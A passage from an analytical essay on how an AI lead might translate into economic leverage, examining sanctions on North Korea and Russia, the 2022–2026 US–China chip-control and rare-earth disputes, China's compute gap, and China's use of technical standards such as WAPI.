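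The record fits Winter-Levy's argument, but the ratio is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. In the sample that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the median sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's, and the size of the gap had little to do with whether sanctions succeeded. Very few of those targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea also resisted much larger states for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, and during that time the main reason not to attack it was its artillery within range of Seoul.

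Total economic output is also a poor measure of leverage. The United States trades almost nothing with North Korea, and South Korea closed its last large joint project with the North, the Kaesong factory park, in 2016, so neither had much left to withdraw. China's economy is smaller than those of the United States and South Korea combined, but China could do far more damage by closing its border with North Korea.

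Nuclear weapons evidently don't protect a state from all economic pressure. Britain had tested its first nuclear weapon four years before the Suez crisis of 1956. When British and French troops invaded Egypt, the United States blocked financial help for the falling pound, and Britain agreed to withdraw within weeks. But Britain was an ally that needed dollars quickly, the Suez Canal was not part of its core territory, and no British government would have threatened Washington with the bomb. Nuclear weapons probably helped North Korea mainly by making it harder for the United States to add the threat of force to economic pressure.

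### Russia's oil and its budget

In the first days of the 2022 invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, roughly half the total. Putin cited Western economic measures when he raised the alert status of his nuclear forces, and he later compared sanctions to a declaration of war, but he went no further. This suggests that a nuclear power will tolerate a very large and sudden economic loss. But once the money was frozen, the West's remaining leverage was the offer to return it, and many European politicians would rather give it to Ukraine.

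The Russian economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022, although the IMF had forecast a fall of 8.5%, and then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth has since slowed. Output fell by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The Kyiv School of Economics' *Russia Chartbook* (2026) puts growth at 1.3% in the second quarter and 1.0% in the third. In October inflation was 6.9% and the central bank's interest rate was 14%.

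The budget deficit for January to October was 5.2 trillion roubles, or 2.3% of GDP, nearly one and a half times what the government originally planned for the whole year (Charter'97's *Russia's Budget Deficit Has Increased* (2026)). Many Western governments run larger deficits, but they can borrow abroad, while Russia relies on its own banks. The European Commission says Russia has spent more than two-thirds of its sovereign wealth fund's liquid assets since the war began.

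Oil was the main target of the sanctions on Russia. In December 2022 the G7 countries capped the price of Russian crude at $60 a barrel. Western companies could ship or insure the oil only if the buyer paid no more than that, so that Russia would keep exporting but earn less. Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025) described this cap as "largely ineffective" by July 2025, when the EU replaced it with one set at 15% below the average market price.

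The new cap was tied to the market price of oil, which rose in 2026 because of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The cap was due to rise to as much as $58 in July, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The EU suspended the adjustment and kept the cap at $44.10 until July 2027 (White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*).

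In October 2026 Russian oil sold for an average of $102.70 a barrel, more than twice the cap on crude. KSE Institute found that a "shadow fleet", mostly old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance, carried 67% of Russia's seaborne oil exports that month, up from 63% in September. Russia earned $21.1 billion that month, even though it had to sell at a discount of $22.30 a barrel. If the discount applied to every barrel, it came to about $4.7 billion on exports of 6.8 million barrels a day.

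Ukrainian drones and the war with Iran probably affected Russia's oil income in 2026 more than any change in sanctions did. Russian tax revenue from oil and gas fell by 17% in the first nine months of the year, which The Insider's *Russia's oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes to Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities and a stronger rouble. In November the same revenue was nearly 45% higher than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026).

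High prices also weakened American enforcement. After Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, Washington temporarily waived sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Russia gained little because "their oil was always going to China", according to Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*. If he was right, the sanctions hadn't kept the oil off the market.

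The crude waiver lapsed in June (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026), but in October Trump lifted sanctions on Russian diesel (Fitzgerald, *Trump lifts US sanctions on Russian diesel amid price surge*, 2026). The diesel licence runs until April 2027 (RFE/RL, *US Permits Transactions in Russian Diesel until April 2027*). Within weeks Trump had also waived sanctions on Russia's trading partners (Mueller, *US sanction waivers are Russian economic boon*, 2026).

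### Denial without compellence

Sanctions reduced what Russia could buy. EU exports to Russia were 66% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and the European Commission says key technologies have become harder for Russia to get, more expensive and lower in quality. Price data support at least part of this. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others. A fixed budget therefore buys Russia about 42% less than it would at the prices others pay.

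Russia nonetheless made more weapons. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that it was producing about three million artillery shells a year, roughly three times what the United States and Europe could make for Ukraine. Shells need little advanced technology, but long-range drones need more. In July 2026 the EU was still trying to break up the drone supply chain with 37 new sanctions listings. Russia might have made even more weapons, or better ones, without sanctions, so its rising output doesn't prove that denial failed.

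Russia found other sources for much of what it lost from Europe. In the same package, the EU added 51 companies and other organisations to its list of those that support Russia's arms industry or help it evade sanctions. Of these, 27 were outside Russia, including 14 in mainland China and Hong Kong, four in Türkiye and three in Kyrgyzstan.

The European Commission says the sanctions are meant to press Russia to leave the battlefield and negotiate. Russia has negotiated, but there is little sign that sanctions have changed what it wants from the war. Without them, Putin might have asked for more or fought harder, but that is difficult to test.

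The EU's gradual approach may have made its sanctions on Russia less effective. Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing the heaviest sanctions at once, because a target that has time will find new suppliers and rally its public. In their data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, although easy cases also end sooner. The EU has adopted 21 packages of sanctions, and Russia has used the time to assemble its tanker fleet. For an AI leader, gradual sanctions would be less likely to provoke a nuclear-armed rival but would give it longer to adapt.

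### What an AI lead could add

AI could most obviously strengthen sanctions by tracing evasion better. AI systems could compare satellite images, ship movements, customs records and company registers, and might identify a disguised tanker or a front company within hours. But finding the tankers is no longer the main difficulty. The EU had sanctioned 673 ships by July 2026, yet the shadow fleet still carried two-thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports that October. To stop this trade, governments would have to seize ships or punish Chinese and Indian buyers, and accept higher oil prices at home. Similarly, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within five days, but most of the money got away.

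AI tracing might help more with small, valuable parts such as drone electronics, which pass through too many traders for human inspectors to follow, though this is a guess. Sanctions evaders also have AI. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Koreans were using its models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

An AI leader could gain more by controlling something the target can't replace. Oil is a poor candidate because so many countries trade it. If a country's banks, factories and hospitals ran on the leader's AI models, the leader could cut them off in a day without intercepting ships. At present, the target could switch to an open-weight model about three months behind the best public ones, and nobody could revoke the copy it had downloaded. A cutoff would do more damage if that gap grew to years, or if the target lacked the chips to run a substitute.

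A hostile nuclear power would probably avoid depending on the leader's AI, and the countries that do depend on it will mostly be friendly. An American AI leader may therefore find Britain and France easier to coerce than Russia or North Korea. A Chinese AI leader would probably have more influence over Pakistan than over the United States.

The effect of sanctions depends heavily on whether another strong state is willing to supply the target. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when a major power helped the target, compared with under six for the rest. If the United States led in AI and cut off Russia, China could sell Russia models that were only months behind. If China led and did the same, Russia would have few other suppliers, because it has already lost most of its trade with the West. An AI lead could therefore give Beijing far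 more leverage over Russia than the same lead would give Washington.

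## Chip controls and rare earths: the United States and China

Russia's oil was hard to cut off partly because many countries trade oil, whereas the best AI chips come from far fewer places. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a similarly strong position in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Since 2022 the United States and China have used these positions against each other.

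### How control of a hub becomes leverage

Weaponized interdependence means using control of a hub in a trade, finance or technology network to watch others or cut them off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that such hubs usually grow without any government planning them. New users join the network that most others already use, and companies save money by routing business through one place. Once everyone depends on the hub, leaving is expensive unless many others leave at the same time.

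A state with legal or physical power over a hub can read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages. American agencies used its records to track terrorist financing, and it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

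The state also needs laws that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. American agencies could collect internet data from American companies but had no comparable power to make those companies cut off whole countries.

Using control of a network hub to coerce other countries encourages them to develop alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the undersea cables that carried the world's telegrams, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts. Farrell and Newman think this pushed Beijing into a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. A country will stay in a network only while it expects less harm from staying than from leaving, and each cutoff increases the harm it expects from staying.

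### The first chip controls and China's first replies

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making advanced ones, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules also covered foreign products made with certain American technology, so Washington claimed authority over ASML's chipmaking machines until the Dutch government adopted similar controls. The department also blacklisted far more Chinese companies, adding 264 in 2024 compared with an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*.

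These controls aimed to deny China technology, much like the West's Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc. American officials said they wanted to slow China's military modernisation, and they did not offer to lift the controls in return for a change in Chinese policy. CSIS notes that the United States had never treated export controls as bargaining chips.

China passed an export control law in 2020, modelled heavily on the American system. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium, germanium and some other materials. In December 2024, after another round of American chip controls, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

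The ban did not make Washington back down. A month later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The trade war of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced very high tariffs on imports from most countries. Within days China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere. The two governments kept raising tariffs until the American rate on Chinese goods reached 145% and the Chinese rate on American goods reached 125%, then cut both sharply at talks in Geneva in May.

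The licences did more damage than the earlier minerals ban. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026) reports that car makers ran short within weeks. Manufacturers use yttrium to coat jet engine turbines. China shipped 333 tons of it to the United States in the eight months before April 2025 and 17 tons afterwards, according to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026). The price of the main magnet metals had risen 40% by late August, far less than the fourfold rise in oil prices in 1973. The physical shortage probably did more harm than the price rise, because a car factory can stop when it lacks a magnet worth a few dollars.

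The calm after Geneva ended within days, when the Commerce Department warned companies around the world that using AI chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of them, could violate American export controls. China tightened its rare-earth licensing, and CSIS says exports stopped entirely. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for aviation equipment and machine tools.

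In a June deal, China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States lifted its new restrictions and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20. Nvidia had weakened this chip to satisfy earlier rules, but Washington had blocked its sale in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart China's shipments of materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

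The next round began in late September, when the Commerce Department's "affiliates rule" extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, so that those companies could not buy through them. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls so far, which added five more rare earths. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) explains that the controls also covered products with even trace amounts of Chinese material. A magnet maker in Germany might therefore need a Chinese licence to sell to an American customer. China copied this method from US controls on foreign-made chips.

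Trump threatened another 100% tariff, but met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut a tariff on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China suspended its October controls for a year and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It kept its licensing of seven rare earths, the measure that had caused the shortages.

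In December 2025 Trump also said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

### The truce in 2026

Both governments kept preparing for the next dispute. In April 2026 China gave its officials power to investigate foreign companies that move supply chains out of the country, and to seize the assets of those that break the new rules. It had already told state-funded data centres to replace foreign AI chips and required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

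Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May raised hopes of a longer minerals truce and produced a Chinese pledge to buy Boeing aircraft. The negotiations over the planes show how much the two economies depend on each other. Chu reported that China wanted the aircraft and spare parts, while Washington said it needed Chinese yttrium to make the engines.

Five weeks later, on 22 June, China put ten American companies and organisations on its export control list. Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had expanded its list of companies with ties to China's military. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which had received $550 million and $1.6 billion of federal investment to reduce American dependence on China. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called the Chinese listing largely symbolic for magnet exports, and neither company reported immediate disruption. But the listing bars anyone,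 in any country, from passing Chinese materials to them. FDD, a Washington think tank, thinks the legal doubt could put off investors even if China never enforces the ban.

In August China barred its companies from dealing with seven American firms and organisations, mostly over sanctions related to Xinjiang, and tightened controls on drones bound for the United States. *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) calls this a response to several American restrictions. In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security and urged the United States to use the two countries' new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

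None of this ended the truce. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two sides proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, which they have yet to finalise. On 9 November, a day before the truce was due to lapse, China extended its side of it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists what remains suspended, including the October 2025 mineral controls, a 24% tariff on American goods and measures against 27 listings of American firms. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths is still in force.

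A week later the Commerce Department announced the largest change to its chip controls since Busan. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the old rules did little to prevent. The new rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

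The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

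China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. But on 24 November it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban, also to 10 January, and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets. China could easily have retaliated by letting the pause expire. A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options". Xi also has good reason to avoid a new trade war before a leadership congress in 2027.

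In early December, attention in Washington turned to the Pentagon's dependence on Chinese minerals. The Star's *Pentagon’s tougher China mineral rules risk disrupting US weapons supply* (2026) reported that more than 28,000 components in nearly 1,400 American weapons systems contain four minerals whose supply China dominates. Tougher Pentagon rules against Chinese minerals could therefore disrupt the arms production they are meant to protect.

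### What each side gave up

The table lists what both countries lost from the main moves. "None" in the second column means that the government restricted trade without asking for anything in return.

| Move | Demand | Cost to the target | Cost to the side that acted | What the target gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 onwards | None | Fewer and weaker chips | Lost sales; faster Chinese substitution | Nothing |
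| China's minerals ban, December 2024 | Implicitly, fewer chip controls | Scarcer, dearer metals | Lost American customers | Nothing at first |
| US tariffs, April 2025 | A smaller trade deficit, action on fentanyl | Lost exports | Higher import costs, then rare-earth shortages | Little; both sides cut tariffs in May |
| China's rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Lower tariffs, later fewer chip controls | Stopped production lines | Lost exports; customers sought other suppliers | The block on H20 sales |
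| US curbs on design software and ethane, May 2025 | Rare-earth shipments | Threat to chip design and plastics | Lost exports; more Chinese money for rival software | China issued licences again |
| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | None | Thousands more firms under controls | Chinese retaliation | Nothing; the US suspended the rule |
| China's wider controls, October 2025 | Withdrawal of new US controls | Threat to factories worldwide | Closer cooperation among its customers | The affiliates rule for a year; 10 points of tariff |
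| China's listing of MP Materials and others, June 2026 | None stated; retaliation for a Pentagon list | Legal doubt for investors | Little so far | Nothing |
| US rule on rented computing, November 2026 | None | Possible loss of rented and smuggled chips | Lost chip sales and friction with five countries | Nothing so far |

Many analysts conclude that China, though behind in AI, used minerals to make the United States back down. Kelly and Hirson write in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* that China forced Trump to negotiate by withholding rare earths and magnets. Lutnick's remark about the H20 is stronger evidence because he was in charge of the controls. The United States had said the controls protected its security, but it relaxed one of them in exchange for metals.

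The conclusion is largely right, but the concessions were smaller than they look. Most of the measures Washington gave up in June were only a few weeks old, and it had imposed them mainly to have something to trade. The affiliates rule was a month old when Trump suspended it. China also gave up recent measures at Busan. The core controls of October 2022 stayed in place, including those on chipmaking equipment, which may matter most in the long run.

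The United States also had reasons other than minerals for allowing chip sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard for them. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Trump "believes in tech exports to China" whatever others in Washington want. The H200 decision came after the truce, when the shortage had eased, so it is hard to call it a concession under pressure.

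The minerals may have worked better as deterrence. After Busan, according to CSIS, the United States effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China. It could have closed the loophole for rented chips at any time, but it waited more than a year, until shortly after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections had strengthened Washington's China hawks. China's leverage delayed the rule and perhaps made it milder, but did not prevent it.

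The United States' lead in AI did not protect it from a shortage of the rare earth dysprosium. A state can be years ahead in one technology and still depend on its rival for an ordinary material whose supply takes years to replace. If China led in AI and still refined most of the world's rare earths, it would have both sources of leverage, and the United States would have to rely on others, such as aircraft parts and access to its consumers.

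### How much computing power China has lost

The chip controls have done much more to deny China computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had as much computing power as about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

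SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. According to Epoch AI, a Google site held the world record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so China's best sites are about two years behind. The gap will probably grow, because the record has been doubling every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will not reach 141,000 H100-equivalents until early 2028.

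The comparison covers only single sites, and two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. Chip production gives a broader comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

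Even that figure depends on foreign parts. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Electricity and buildings constrain China much less. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

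China gets much of its computing power in other ways. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, many of which went on to China. The November rule won't stop all renting and smuggling, but if it did, China would lose nearly two fifths of the computing power in that forecast. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect.

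Legal sales could easily outweigh the smuggling. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Denying China that much computing power therefore depends heavily on which sales the American president allows.

Some Chinese chips look better than the Huawei figures suggest. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX reports that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But a good result for one chip is little evidence of how many its maker can produce. Chinese chips also run on less reliable software, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

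Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, a smaller gap than the one in hardware. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in models by renting foreign chips, using their own chips more efficiently and training on the outputs of American models. A company can train a flagship model on one good cluster, but it needs far more hardware to serve a billion users or run millions of AI agents. The chip shortage may therefore hurt China's use of AI more than its benchmark scores. The shortage could also put China further behind over time if computing power speeds up AI research.

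Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, according to SemiAnalysis, which is some evidence that the controls slowed Chinese development. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is right, the controls have made such training more expensive without preventing it.

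The controls have not moved Chinese policy in the direction Washington wants. China has put more money into its own chips, and CSIS argues that the controls united officials and companies that had been less committed to doing without American technology. When Washington restricted chip-design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to local rivals, and the sense of urgency continued after the restrictions ended.

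### How long mineral leverage lasts

Many American officials accept that China won the bargaining of 2025 but expect its advantage to fade. That advantage comes from having roughly 85% to 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths and making nearly all the magnets. Rare earths are not especially rare, and other countries can build refineries and magnet factories. Shortly before Busan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to reduce American dependence within 18 to 24 months, or between spring and autumn 2027.

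Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, argues that each Chinese restriction speeds up efforts to build supply outside China. MP Materials has revived refining at its California mine with the Pentagon's help. In 2025 it announced a second magnet factory, due to open in 2028, that would raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. The chemicals company Solvay aims to supply 30% of Europe's demand for refined magnet metals from its French plant by 2030. An American-backed gallium plant in Western Australia should produce about 100 tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of world supply, and its first output was due around the end of 2026.

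These amounts are small compared with China's output of more than 200,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year, but the most urgent needs are also small. Before the controls, the United States imported only about 500 tons of Chinese yttrium a year. A few modest plants could supply American missile and jet engine makers long before anyone outside China could supply the world's car industry. China's leverage over American weapons may therefore fade sooner than its leverage over the American economy, although arms makers still have to find and test replacements for thousands of parts.

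Japan's experience suggests reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths is slow. China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan spent more than a decade cutting China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. High prices then helped an earlier owner reopen the California mine, but prices fell and the company went bankrupt in 2015. When China imposed new controls on Japan in January 2026, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in two months. Bessent's timetable looks optimistic by comparison, though Washington is spending far more than Japan did and has promised MP Materials a minimum price.

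China is also looking for new sources of leverage to replace its existing ones. Its officials have held early talks with makers of solar-panel equipment about limiting exports of the best machines to the United States. American leverage weakens in the same way as Chinese leverage, as customers turn to other suppliers. In a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 54% said they had lost business because of export licence delays, and many of their customers went to foreign competitors.

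Kelly and Hirson think the truce rests on each side's ability to disrupt the other's supply chains, so it will weaken if one side ends its dependence before the other. On present forecasts, the United States would do so first. New mines and refineries should cover its most urgent mineral needs by about 2028, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. For a couple of years, the United States might then be able to tighten chip controls with much less fear of retaliation. China can foresee this, which gives it a reason to restrict mineral exports while that would still hurt the United States.

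### A trade dispute between nuclear powers

Neither government has treated these restrictions as a nuclear matter. When China objected to the November rule, it promised to protect its "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That wording overlaps with the core interests in its 2011 white paper, but China threatened unspecified countermeasures, and its earlier countermeasures had been tariffs, licences and blacklists. When China withheld metals used in American missiles and fighter jets, the United States responded with tariff threats, software controls and subsidies for mines.

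The American chip controls are useful evidence about whether an AI leader could force limits on a rival's AI programme. They already partly limit China's programme without its consent, and in four years they have led to nothing worse than a trade war. But China has stayed within months of the American frontier and is confident that it can eventually make its own advanced chips. Its leaders might see the same controls very differently if American models were several years ahead and they no longer expected to catch up.

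## Technical standards as leverage: Chinese Wi-Fi, 5G and AI

A government can withhold chips or rare earths by stopping shipments. A technical standard, the agreed specification that lets different companies' products work together, is harder to withhold because anyone can usually read it. China has nonetheless had a national strategy for setting standards since 2018. *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans et al., 2025) describes standards as a source of geopolitical power that Europe has neglected. It is much less clear that a state can use that power to coerce a rival.

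### How a standard gives power

A popular standard, like a payment network, attracts users because it already has so many, which economists call a network effect. Suppose that standards A and B have quality *q*, that each has *n* users, that every extra user is worth *b* to the others, and that switching costs *c*. One user acting alone will leave A for B only if

*q*_B − *q*_A > *b*(*n*_A − *n*_B) + *c*.

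Suppose standard A has 90% of users, standard B has 10%, and each percentage point is worth $1 to a buyer. For a buyer who switches alone, B has to be better by $80 plus the cost of switching. If everyone moves together, B has to be better only by the cost of switching. A government can arrange this within its own market by making B compulsory. The cost of leaving also limits what A's owner can demand, since users won't give up more than that to stay.

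Many standards include patented inventions, so every company that makes a compliant product owes royalties to the patent owners. The owners normally promise to license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Companies whose designs are chosen for the standard can also start selling sooner, because their engineers already know the design and their competitors have to rework their products.

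A standard's designers may also know its weaknesses. Rühlig (2021), in *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, reports that experts disagree about this, because rival engineers in standards bodies can check each design for flaws. The American record suggests this scrutiny can fail for years. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. The standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after the Edward Snowden leaks. In 2018 ISO members rejected two other NSA designs, partly out of distrust. A state can use a hidden flaw for spying, but threatening to use it would reveal that the flaw exists.

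Coercion would more likely come from dependence on suppliers. In Rühlig's example, a country that adopts another's railway standards can then buy parts and extensions only from the other country's companies. The supplier's government could demand political concessions in return for maintenance, or the customer might avoid offending it before any demand is made. Rühlig lists Chinese-financed lines in Indonesia, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Laos that could create this dependence, but his example of a concession is hypothetical.

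### Votes and adoption

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives every country one vote. In ISO and IEC, which cover most industrial and electrical products, each country's national standards body has a vote. To pass, a draft normally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, works mainly through companies. It looks for consensus, and if it has to vote, a proposal needs 71% to pass. Rühlig put Chinese companies' share of the votes at about 25% and European companies' at about a third. At full turnout, Chinese companies could not pass a proposal alone and would fall just short of blocking one. They also don't always vote together. In 2016 Lenovo at first backed a coding method that the American company Qualcomm favoured over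 Huawei's, and Chinese internet users later accused it of disloyalty.

Winning a vote at a standards body doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product, and a product can become a standard through sales alone, as Microsoft Windows did. In 2019, Huawei and its partners proposed a redesigned internet protocol, "New IP", to the ITU. Western governments and engineers objected that it could make surveillance easier, and the ITU did not adopt it. Even if it had, internet companies could have kept using the existing protocols.

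Laws can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. World Trade Organization (WTO) members are supposed to base their technical rules on international standards, and a member that deviates without good reason can lose a trade case. China has also promoted its standards through bilateral deals, signing 90 agreements with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. Rühlig reports that Chinese experts consider most of these agreements vague and ineffective.

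### WAPI, 2003–2011

In May 2003 China issued a wireless standard with its own security system, called WAPI, and said that all wireless network equipment sold in the country would have to use it from December. WAPI relied on a secret encryption algorithm that foreign companies could access only through designated Chinese firms, often their competitors. Updegrove (2004), in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*, counted 24 of these firms.

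American companies first raised the matter with Chinese officials, who postponed the deadline to June 2004. The companies then asked Washington for help, according to a timeline from ANSI, the American standards body. In March 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell, the commerce secretary and the US trade representative jointly wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers. eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004) reported that Intel and Broadcom, which made many of the world's Wi-Fi chips, had said they would not develop WAPI equipment.

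China gave in on 21 April, about six weeks before the deadline. The office of the US trade representative announced that China would suspend the requirement indefinitely and revise WAPI with comments from foreign firms (USTR, 2004). China also said its phone companies could choose their own third-generation mobile standard and its regulators would stay out of royalty negotiations.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard, in competition with 802.11i, the security system for ordinary Wi-Fi. ISO members rejected it in March 2006. CERNET, China's academic network, reported eight votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. According to InformationWeek, some members complained that China had developed WAPI in a fairly closed process and had not disclosed some of its algorithms, and that WAPI seemed incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. WAPI's promoters accused their rivals of "dirty tricks",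 and China said it would use the system at home anyway (Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006)).

China later recovered part of what it had conceded. Until 2009 its regulators approved no phones with Wi-Fi, so the first iPhones officially sold there had it disabled. That September, Chinese officials told the United States that they would approve Wi-Fi phones only if the phones also supported WAPI. In the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), the United States complained that China had no written rule requiring this. Foreign companies complied, and a Motorola engineer told China Daily (2010) that adding WAPI was cheap because it needed only a software update. Few people ever used WAPI, and China withdrew a second ISO proposal in 2011.

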